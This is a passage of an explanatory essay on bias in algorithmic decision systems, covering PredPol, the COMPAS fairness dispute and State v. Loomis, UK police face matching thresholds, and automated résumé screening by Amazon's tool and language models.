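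The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same division, so any distortion that built up in the crime records would have affected both. PredPol's founders conducted this research (The Markup, 2021).

The Markup, a news organisation, carried out the first independent study of PredPol's actual forecasts across the country. The study was possible only because the technology site Gizmodo had found more than 7 million of the forecasts on the open web. They covered 38 cities and counties and disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. This pattern does not prove that the forecasts were wrong, since crime may have been higher in those neighbourhoods, or show what officers did when they arrived.

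*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied the effects of PredPol patrols in one large, unnamed jurisdiction. In November 2019, police there added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to choose patrol areas. The software kept choosing areas from the old list of crimes in the background, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare areas officers were told to patrol with similar areas they would have been told to patrol without the change.

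The patrols prevented about three serious property or violent crimes for every 1,000 marked areas. They also widened the gap in arrests between Black and white people. The gap widened for serious violent crime because arrests of white people fell. There was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people rose for traffic incidents.

Jabri's findings are compatible with the Los Angeles trial, because an algorithm may choose places no worse than an analyst does while patrols in those places still affect Black and white residents differently. The findings also complicate the theory of the feedback loop, since the loop's direction depends on which crimes the police put into the system. Patrols that deter burglary reduce the number of burglaries on record, which should lower the next forecast for that area, but the forecast rises if patrols lead officers to discover more offences.

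That choice gives police forces much of the responsibility. They decide which records to use, where officers go and what officers do there. The official in charge of PredPol in Jabri's jurisdiction said the change in crime types had happened randomly, which suggests nobody there treated it as an important decision. Lum and Isaac worry that software makes such choices harder to challenge, because a police chief who once had to justify a deployment can now point to a forecast.

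PredPol deserves some credit for publishing its formula and leaving out drug crime. But because the company understood the danger of selective enforcement, it also had reason to let outsiders check its forecasts. Any police force that has put drug arrests into such a system since 2016 could reasonably have foreseen the problem.

### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) gives individual defendants risk scores from 1 to 10. The company Northpointe, later renamed equivant, developed it. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2016 that the scores were based on 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records.

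ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, where courts used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters matched the scores to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated any score above 4, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

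| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of medium or high scores followed by a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

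ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high risk score, and among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low one.

In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe said that it "unequivocally rejects" this conclusion. Its argument rested on the last row of the table, where a medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white defendants. The company considered this the right test of fairness, and it regarded the unequal error rates as a natural result of applying an unbiased score to groups with different levels of risk.

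Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's two-year files contained too many people with new arrests, because ProPublica had not applied its two-year cut-off to them as it had to everyone else. This made the base rates in the table too high. It barely affected the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people without a new arrest, so the central finding still holds.

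### Why both sides' figures could be correct

Chouldechova showed that the two sides were arguing about quantities that a single equation ties together. It uses four of them:

- p is the group's base rate of new arrests.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score flagged. It equals one minus the false negative rate.
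- FPR is the false positive rate.

In a group of N people, the score correctly flags TPR × p × N and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and PPV and TPR are both 0.6. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people are arrested again, and the score flags 300 of them. Because only 60 per cent of flags are correct, the score also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who are not arrested again, a false positive rate of 0.40. In a group with a base rate of 0.3, the score correctly flags 180 of the 300 people who are arrested again and wrongly flags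 120 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 0.17.

As in the loan example, better code cannot remove this difference, so somebody has to decide which equality to give up. Chouldechova describes three options: let the false negative rates differ, let the false positive rates differ, or let a high score mean different things for different groups. Under the first option, a high score could have kept the same meaning for both groups, and Black defendants in Broward County could have had the same false positive rate as white defendants, but the score would have missed about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest.

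Chouldechova thinks the third option may sometimes be best, for example with a different cut-off for each group. But Green notes in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) that setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants would often break the law against disparate treatment.

The choice matters most when a high score leads to punishment. Suppose every medium or high score added 12 months to a sentence. On ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not have been arrested again would then serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not have been arrested again (12 × (0.4485 − 0.2345)). If a high score led to drug treatment or help finding work, the same difference could be an advantage for Black defendants. The vendor cannot make the choice alone, because courts and legislatures decide how scores are used. They are also better placed to justify the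 choice in public.

### When the label is an arrest

Both sides of the dispute used new arrests to judge whether a prediction was right. Chouldechova warns that the outcome of interest is a new offence, which the data do not contain. Suppose that 40 per cent of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch three-quarters of the offenders in one group and half of those in the other. The recorded reoffending rates would be 30 and 20 per cent. A score that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the first group as more dangerous, and it would pass both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's. The health-care score also relied on an unreliable label, but here the label makes the disadvantaged group look riskier and so exposes its members to more punishment.

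Unequal policing may not explain the whole gap, however. Green argues that, apart from any bias in arrests, Black Americans face a higher average risk of committing crimes because past and present discrimination has shaped their living conditions. On this view, even a perfect record of offences would show a difference, and using a perfectly accurate score would send a larger share of Black defendants to jail before trial. Such a score would satisfy both definitions of fairness because it would make no errors, but Green thinks it would still punish Black communities for conditions unjustly imposed on them.

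Green therefore argues that choosing between fairness measures is not the main task. The measures conflict because an oppressed group has higher rates of whatever the score measures as risk, and the conflict does harm because the authorities punish people for that risk. Reformers can address either cause. Green's "relational" response reduces the inequalities that produce the difference in risk. The "structural" response reduces the stakes of the decision, for example by jailing fewer people before trial for crimes they are predicted to commit.

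The strength of Green's proposal is that it brings back options the usual argument leaves out, much as a lender can offer better terms instead of only granting or refusing a loan. It does not refute the mathematics, and Green does not suggest that it does. However, most of the people who can take those options are legislators and officials with control over housing, schools or criminal law. A judge still has to decide whether to release each defendant, and may have a risk score to consider.

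### State v. Loomis

A Wisconsin case tested how a judge may use such a score. Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences related to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison.

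The prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment, which together suggested that he was at "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced Loomis to a total of six years of confinement, followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis appealed, arguing that the score had violated his right to due process. He said that he could not check its accuracy because Northpointe kept its method secret, that it relied on information about groups when he had a right to an individual sentence, and that it improperly took gender into account. His expert witness testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin or from another state.

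In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The court accepted that the judge had independent reasons for refusing probation, and the judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The court also reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and records used to calculate his score, even though the company kept their weighting secret.

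The ruling did restrict later use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. They may use them as one factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also explain what else supports their decision. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports that the scores must come with written warnings about their limits.

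The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate, because a judge who decides that a person cannot be supervised safely in the community will usually send that person to prison, as happened to Loomis. The requirement for independent reasons is also weaker than it looks, because seeing a high score may make the other evidence more convincing to the judge. Neither the judge nor an appeal court can easily tell whether this has happened.

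The decision makes the judge responsible for using the score properly but gives the judge little means of checking it, because it does not require Northpointe to disclose its formula. A defendant who believes a judge relied on an improper factor has to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, which is especially difficult when the possible fault is in a calculation that neither of them can see.

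## Face matching on the UK Police National Database

In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that the software they use to match faces on the Police National Database suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They adopted a remedy, then abandoned it a month later because it produced too few leads.

Researchers had already shown that face software can make unequal errors. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The worst product was wrong about 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while no product was wrong about more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies had narrowed the gap. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which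 the first study had not tested, was wrong about 31 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women, so bad publicity had probably helped push the first three companies to improve. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, so these figures do not carry over to police searches. But after 2018, anyone buying face software had reason to check it for unequal errors.

### How a search works

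The Police National Database lets UK forces share intelligence. It went live in 2011, and officers have been able to search it by face since 2013, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month, using an algorithm from the company Cognitec.

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person from a source such as a CCTV camera, a doorbell or social media. The software compares this face with a gallery of about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. It scores each photograph for similarity and returns those above a threshold, with the highest score first. A trained operator looks at these candidates. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it alongside the other evidence.

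If the gallery has no photograph of the burglar in the CCTV footage, every candidate the search returns is the wrong person. The risk falls on people in the gallery, who may become suspects because they look like the burglar.

As a hypothetical example of the threshold's effect, suppose police search for 1,000 suspects from each of two groups, A and B, and half the suspects in each group have a photograph in the gallery.

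| | A, high threshold | A, low threshold | B, high threshold | B, low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect in gallery, right person returned (of 500) | 400 | 475 | 400 | 475 |
| Suspect not in gallery, wrong person returned (of 500) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

Lowering the threshold produces 75 more correct leads in each group, but also 5 more wrong leads in A and 45 more in B. About 6 per cent of the extra leads in A are wrong, compared with 38 per cent in B. This happens if the software tends to give strangers in B higher similarity scores than strangers in A, because a lower threshold then lets more of them through. Detectives gain the same number of correct leads in both groups, but most of the harm from the extra wrong leads falls on people in B.

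### The laboratory test

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned a test of the Cognitec software. Researchers at the National Physical Laboratory photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). They took some pictures in the style of custody photographs and others with phones and cameras, and the volunteers added selfies. The gallery contained about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people.

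In 3,513 searches, the gallery included another photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the gallery, so anyone the software returned was a false match. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold.

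| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found, when in gallery | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False positive identification rate, everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White people | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Asian people | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black people | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
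| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches for any group. At 0.80, it made them in 9.9 per cent of searches for Black women and 0.1 per cent of searches for white women. This is the source of the widely repeated claim that errors were about 100 times as common for Black women. That ratio is imprecise because the test included only 60 Black women and the software made almost no errors for white women, but the gap is far too large to be chance. At 0.70, the software is much worse for both groups but the ratio falls to about 5, so quoting the ratio without the threshold could make the worse setting sound fairer.

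The results were also unequal at the high threshold of 0.90, where the software found 97.9 per cent of the Asian people who were in the gallery, 91.3 per cent of the white people and 86.9 per cent of the Black people. Missing a suspect can let down a victim, but it does not put an innocent person under suspicion.

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, have refused to disclose the threshold in use. But the Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the gallery. This fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's results, where the figure at 0.85 was only 97.4 per cent.

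Even at a known threshold, the table does not show how often police searches go wrong. The volunteers' photographs were sharp and close up, unlike much CCTV footage. The test gallery was also about a hundredth of the size of the real one. If every comparison between strangers had the same small chance m of passing the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false match among N photographs would be

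1 − (1 − m)^N

If the chance of a false match in each comparison, m, were one in ten million, the chance of at least one false match in a search would be 1.8 per cent with 180,000 photographs and 85 per cent with 19 million. Real comparisons are not independent and blurred images change the scores, so this calculation cannot give the true rate. But it shows that a threshold that is safe for a small gallery may not be safe for a large one.

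### Whose photographs are in the gallery

The software can suggest only people whose photographs the police hold. Because police take these photographs on arrest, the collection reflects past police attention as well as past crime. In the arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory used, Black people made up 9.6 per cent of the Asian, Black and white people arrested, but only 4.0 per cent of the population of England and Wales in the 2021 census.

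Many people in the gallery have no conviction. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that large numbers of them had never been charged. Police should have deleted some of these photographs. Computer Weekly reported that one biometrics commissioner put the number of unlawfully held images in the hundreds of thousands, while another thought there were probably several million.

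Who the police search for also affects who comes up as a candidate. False matches usually belong to the same group as the person searched for, so frequent searches for Black suspects would put more Black people on candidate lists even if the software treated every group alike. The laboratory reweighted its searches to match the arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women were then 1 per cent of the people searched for but 9 per cent of the top-ranked false candidates, while white men were 69 per cent of the people searched for and 29 per cent of the false candidates. Part of this shift comes from the test gallery, which had as many Black women as white men. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the software's own bias, so better software would leave some of the inequality in place.

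### Why the police reversed the higher threshold

The first warning came in 2022, from Home Office tests of Cognitec's software after a 2021 upgrade. The tests found many more correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and uneven results across racial groups. Wilding and Boffey reported this and the events that followed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the police chiefs' council.

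The National Physical Laboratory sent its initial findings to the Home Office in March 2024, according to *Police*, a written parliamentary answer by the policing minister (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs heard about the bias that September. Their council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. The council reversed its order the following month. Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, and the public did not learn of it until December 2025.

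The drop from 56 to 14 per cent does not show how many correct matches the police lost. Out of every 1,000 searches, 420 stopped producing a possible match, but a possible match may be the wrong person. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 per cent of the correct matches. The much larger fall in practice could mean that true matches from blurred CCTV score too low to pass, in which case the police lost many good leads. It could also mean that most of the missing matches were false. To find out, the police would need to count how many matches at each setting turned out to be correct. The documents record that forces found the results "of limited benefit", but this does not show how many were correct.

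The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, could not have asked for one. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, the deputy commissioner said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. By then the Home Office had known of the laboratory's findings for about 20 months.

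Besides raising the threshold, the police had the option of upgrading the software. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec had produced newer versions. In one evaluation, the false match rate for the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9 per cent with a 2018 version to 0.5 per cent with a 2024 version. An upgrade would have taken longer than changing a setting, but it might have reduced the bias without losing as many leads.

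### Do trained people catch the errors?

The Home Office defends the software by saying that it makes no decisions. Police must treat a match as intelligence, meaning a lead to investigate rather than evidence of guilt. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at it, and they must find other evidence before acting. The Home Office says these safeguards were in place before the test and reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person.

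A careful officer will reject some false matches, for example when the candidate is 30 years too old. But the software picks the closest faces out of 19 million, so the wrong people it returns will often resemble the suspect, and these are the hardest to reject. The National Physical Laboratory did not test operators, so its study does not measure how much bias they remove. Even if operators caught every mistake before an arrest, police would still examine innocent Black women more often than innocent white women.

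The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to check whether the safeguards worked. The inspectorate had itself told forces to "fully exploit" the searches and to run one before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the inspection report, which came out in November 2026. Inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some did too little checking before they acted. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred images and images with several faces, which made the results less reliable.

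These findings contradict the claim that people properly check every match, although "a small number of cases" suggests that most officers are more careful. But the Home Office had said it was safe to keep using biased software because people check the matches, so those checks have to be dependable. The inspectorate also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

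Alvi Choudhury's case shows how the check can fail. In January 2026, police handcuffed the 26-year-old software engineer at his home in Southampton and held him for almost ten hours over a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth reported in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police had used the software, which confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Choudhury had never been to Milton Keynes, and he said the man in the footage looked ten years younger. His solicitor, Iain Gould, adds in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (2026) that police held the photograph that led to this arrest only because they had wrongly arrested him before.

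In this case, the check failed after the police had reissued their training and guidance in response to the laboratory's findings. A single case cannot show that the software's racial bias caused the error, since a face search can produce false matches for anyone.

Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned because of a false match. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says that police do not log their use of the searches, so people may become suspects without knowing why. If so, many mistakes would never be discovered. The APCC (2025), which represents the elected commissioners who oversee local forces, attributed the absence of known harm more to luck than to design.

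### Who was responsible for the setting

The vendor in the health-care case probably ought to have known about the bias, but the police chiefs did know. They could also reduce it, since their council raised the threshold and then lowered it again within weeks. The bias was therefore no longer an accident of the software's design, because the chiefs had chosen to accept it to get more leads.

Whether that choice was reckless, in Douglas's sense of knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, depends on how valuable the extra leads were. The chiefs could argue that an unsolved rape or burglary is also a harm, and that many of the victims are women or belong to the same ethnic groups as the people wrongly matched. That is a serious argument, but assessing it requires figures for the crimes solved and the people wrongly investigated at each threshold. The police could have kept the low threshold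 only for the gravest crimes, which would have exposed far fewer people to false matches. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak reason to override fundamental rights and probably would not survive legal scrutiny.

Official accounts divide the responsibility between the Home Office and police forces. Jones (2025), in *Police*, describes the Home Office as the system's provider and the forces as its users, who must satisfy themselves that they comply with the Public Sector Equality Duty. This duty requires public bodies to have due regard to equality when making decisions. Under this division, the Home Office supplied the test results and the forces had to act on them. But the Home Office also chose the software, and it knew of the findings six months before the police chiefs did.

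Choudhury is seeking damages from Thames Valley Police, the force that used the software in his case. His claim may establish whether its officers checked the match properly. It is much less likely to settle whether the police chiefs should have lowered the threshold, and officers can be blamed for errors that a decision higher up made more common.

### The replacement software and the planned law

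The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photographs as the Cognitec test. Idemia's scores run on a different scale. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the software found every person who was in the gallery and made no false matches, so there were no differences between groups. Differences appeared outside this range. At a threshold of 7,727, for instance, it found 95.3 per cent of Black men and 90.2 per cent of Black women.

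This is a large improvement, but the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) overstates the result in calling the new algorithm proven to be without bias. The test showed that the algorithm can run without errors when the photographs are clear and the gallery is small. The range of settings that avoid errors could be narrower, or could disappear, with CCTV images and millions more faces in the gallery.

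Police could also move outside that range. The Home Office says in its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test that it will monitor the system and that policing can consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". This leaves the police free to make the same trade-off as in 2024. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary in a March letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether police would have to stay within the unbiased settings and how the government counted arrests that followed a false match.

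In December 2025 the Home Office expected to start operational tests of the new algorithm early in 2026. By November 2026 it was promising that forces could begin using it in 2027. The old software seems to have stayed in heavy use in the meantime. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face-matching software, reports that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74 per cent returned a possible match. It attributes these figures to the inspectorate. The match rate under the higher threshold was only 14 per cent, so the police had probably not gone back to that threshold.

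No single law governs these searches. The government announced on 4 November 2026 that it would create one, along with a watchdog that could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Police would have to use software that had passed independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), from the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan but asks who will judge whether a particular use is acceptable, which rules Parliament will write into the law itself, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. The new rules are to be part of the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not put before Parliament as of 17 November.

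A duty to test would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, because the police chiefs already had the results of an independent test. The watchdog could prevent another reversal only if it received such results promptly and had the power to make the police use a particular threshold.

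## Automated hiring, from Amazon's tool to the Workday case

In the British police searches, the Home Office supplied the software and local forces used it. Similarly, one company usually builds hiring software and other employers use it. An American court is now considering whether rejected applicants can sue the builder. An earlier tool, which Amazon built for itself, shows how such software can disadvantage women even without data on applicants' gender.

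### What Amazon's tool learned

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported its failure for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, after speaking to five people who knew the project. The team trained its models on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years. Most came from men, as Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) notes. By 2015 the team had realised that the models did not rate men and women neutrally for software and other technical jobs.

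The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", for example in the name of a sports team, and those of graduates from certain women's colleges. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, presumes that few of Amazon's existing engineers had attended those colleges.

Amazon edited the models to treat such terms as neutral. But the models also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which Dastin reports were more common on male engineers' résumés. By early 2017 Amazon had given up on the tool because it could not rule out that the models would learn other ways to discriminate, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. The tool's results were also close to random.

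Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone. Nobody outside the company can tell whether any woman was denied a job because of it. Responsibility is unusually easy to assign here because one company chose the data, had the evidence of the fault and could end the project.

### How ordinary words become proxies for sex

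A hypothetical example shows why deleting words did not fix the problem. An employer has records of 1,000 equally able applicants, 800 men and 200 women. Its managers hired 160 of the men (20 per cent) and 20 of the women (10 per cent). A model that is not given the applicants' sex learns to predict who was hired, using the words on each résumé.

1. The word "women's" appears on 50 résumés, all from women, and the managers hired 5 of these applicants, or 10 per cent. They hired 175 of the other 950, or 18.4 per cent. The model therefore lowers the score of anyone who uses the word.
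2. The team deletes the word. The verb "executed" appears on half of the men's résumés and a fifth of the women's. Among men, those who use it had no better chance than those who do not, and the same is true among women. Yet the managers hired 84 of the 440 people who used it (19.1 per cent) and 96 of the 560 who did not (17.1 per cent), because most of its users are men. The model raises the score of anyone who uses it.
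3. The team could delete "executed" too, but a résumé contains hundreds of words, and many of them differ slightly in frequency between men and women.

Such small differences add up quickly. If four verbs each follow the pattern of "executed", and people choose each verb independently of the others, the odds that an applicant is a man are

(odds before reading) × (ratio for verb 1) × … × (ratio for verb 4)

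Women wrote a fifth of the résumés, so the odds that an applicant is a man start at 4 to 1. Each of the four verbs multiplies those odds by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if it appears and by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if it is missing. For an applicant who uses all four, the odds rise to about 156 to 1. An applicant who uses none of them has a 62 per cent probability of being a woman, up from 20 per cent.

The fault is in using managers' past hiring decisions as the label. Because the managers preferred men, anything that helps reveal an applicant's sex also helps predict whether they got the job. Deleting words makes the model less accurate at reproducing those decisions, but it is still trained to reproduce them. A better label, such as job performance, would help, although an employer has it only for the people it hired, and managers' ratings can be biased too. The employer could also measure how many men and women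 pass and adjust the model, but it would need to record applicants' sex, which the designers had deliberately left out.

A mostly male set of résumés would not necessarily produce this result. If the managers had hired women and men at the same rate, the word "women's" would not have predicted anything. But Goodman describes another source of bias. Software that looks for résumés like those in its training data will reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce, even if the managers treated every past applicant fairly.

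### Language models that rank résumés

Employers can now use a language model, software trained on very large amounts of text, to compare résumés with a job description. The resulting ranking can be biased even if the employer's past hiring was fair, because the model uses associations it learned from that text.

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested this in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They used embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For a résumé r and a job description j, the similarity is

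sim(r, j) = (r · j) / (‖r‖ ‖j‖)

which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A recruiter can rank every applicant by this number. A name on the résumé changes r slightly, so it can move an applicant up or down while the qualifications stay the same.

The researchers put names associated with Black and white men and women on more than 500 real résumés and used three models to compare them with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1 per cent of the tests and Black-associated names in about 9 per cent. They favoured men's names in 52 per cent and women's in 11 per cent. These are percentages of tests, and with so many comparisons a small difference can be statistically significant, so they do not mean that a white applicant beats an equally qualified Black applicant 85 per cent of the time.

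Later audits of chat models often find the opposite preference. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often thirteen models answered yes for matched male and female applicants. The gap below is the percentage of yes answers for men minus the percentage for women.

| Model | Gap in percentage points | Applicants favoured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +1.92 | Men |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.11 | Neither |
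| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.03 | Neither |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −2.12 | Women |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −5.80 | Women |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of these five, was the only one of the thirteen models that significantly favoured men, and the only one that favoured white applicants. It accepted the man and refused the woman in 1,750 pairs, and did the reverse in 827. These counts and the 1.92-point gap imply about 48,000 pairs in total, so the model gave both applicants the same answer about 95 per cent of the time. A single employer would find it hard to notice a gap of that size, but it could affect many people if thousands of employers used the model.

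Models that favoured women more also tended to favour Black applicants more. The researchers suspect that both preferences come from alignment, the later stage of training in which companies adjust a model's behaviour. This is plausible, since training a model to avoid one stereotype could push it too far the other way. The correlation alone cannot confirm it, because companies also change the training text between versions. Whatever the cause, an employer that rejects men or white applicants because of their sex or race breaks the same federal law.

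Bias in automated hiring can depend on the model's instructions as well as the model itself. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), found that an instruction not to discriminate worked in simplified tests. Biases appeared when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black and female candidates. A vendor that tests a model with a bare prompt could therefore miss a bias that appears once an employer adds its own text.

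The direction of bias can also change with the job. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with identical ones that had no name. One model, DeepSeek-fast, rated a human resources résumé higher with a woman's name but not with a man's. Gemini-fast rated an underqualified fraud résumé lower with either a man's or a woman's name. Comparing only men's names with women's could have missed that penalty. Some of the models that appeared neutral mostly matched keywords and were poor at judging competence, which makes their equal treatment of little value to applicants.

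In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 randomised résumés. The models gave women higher scores than comparable men, but gave Black men lower ones. An employer that compared only women's scores with men's would have missed the lower scores for Black men.

An employer cannot rely on a published audit that tested a different version of the hiring tool, a different prompt or a different job. A proper test requires information from both the vendor, which knows when it changes the underlying model, and the employer, which knows what instructions and jobs it has added.

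### Whether recruiters correct biased advice

Vendors often say that a person makes the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Mattea Sim, Anna-Maria Gueorguieva and Caliskan tested how much this protects against bias. They asked 528 people to choose among candidates for 16 high- and low-status occupations. The candidates had comparable résumés, with names and group memberships that signalled whether they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that the researchers had programmed to favour particular groups to varying degrees.

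Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured a group, participants did too, up to 90 per cent of the time. The recommendations influenced even some participants who thought them poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand made participants 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype.

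This is strong evidence that people can absorb a system's bias even when they have shown none themselves. It probably overstates the effect in ordinary recruitment, because the candidates were about equally good. Participants had little other basis for choosing, and following the advice didn't lead them to pick worse candidates. A recruiter who sees that the top-ranked candidate lacks a necessary licence will presumably object. But recruiters often have to choose between similar candidates, and in those cases human review may offer little protection against a system's bias.

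Experience may not help much either. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who said they distrusted AI could accept its advice by default when its recommendations were inconsistent. Reviewers also can't reconsider applicants whose résumés the software never shows them.

### When many employers use the same tool

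If one recruiter unfairly dislikes an applicant, the applicant can try elsewhere. This works less well when the other employers use the same software.

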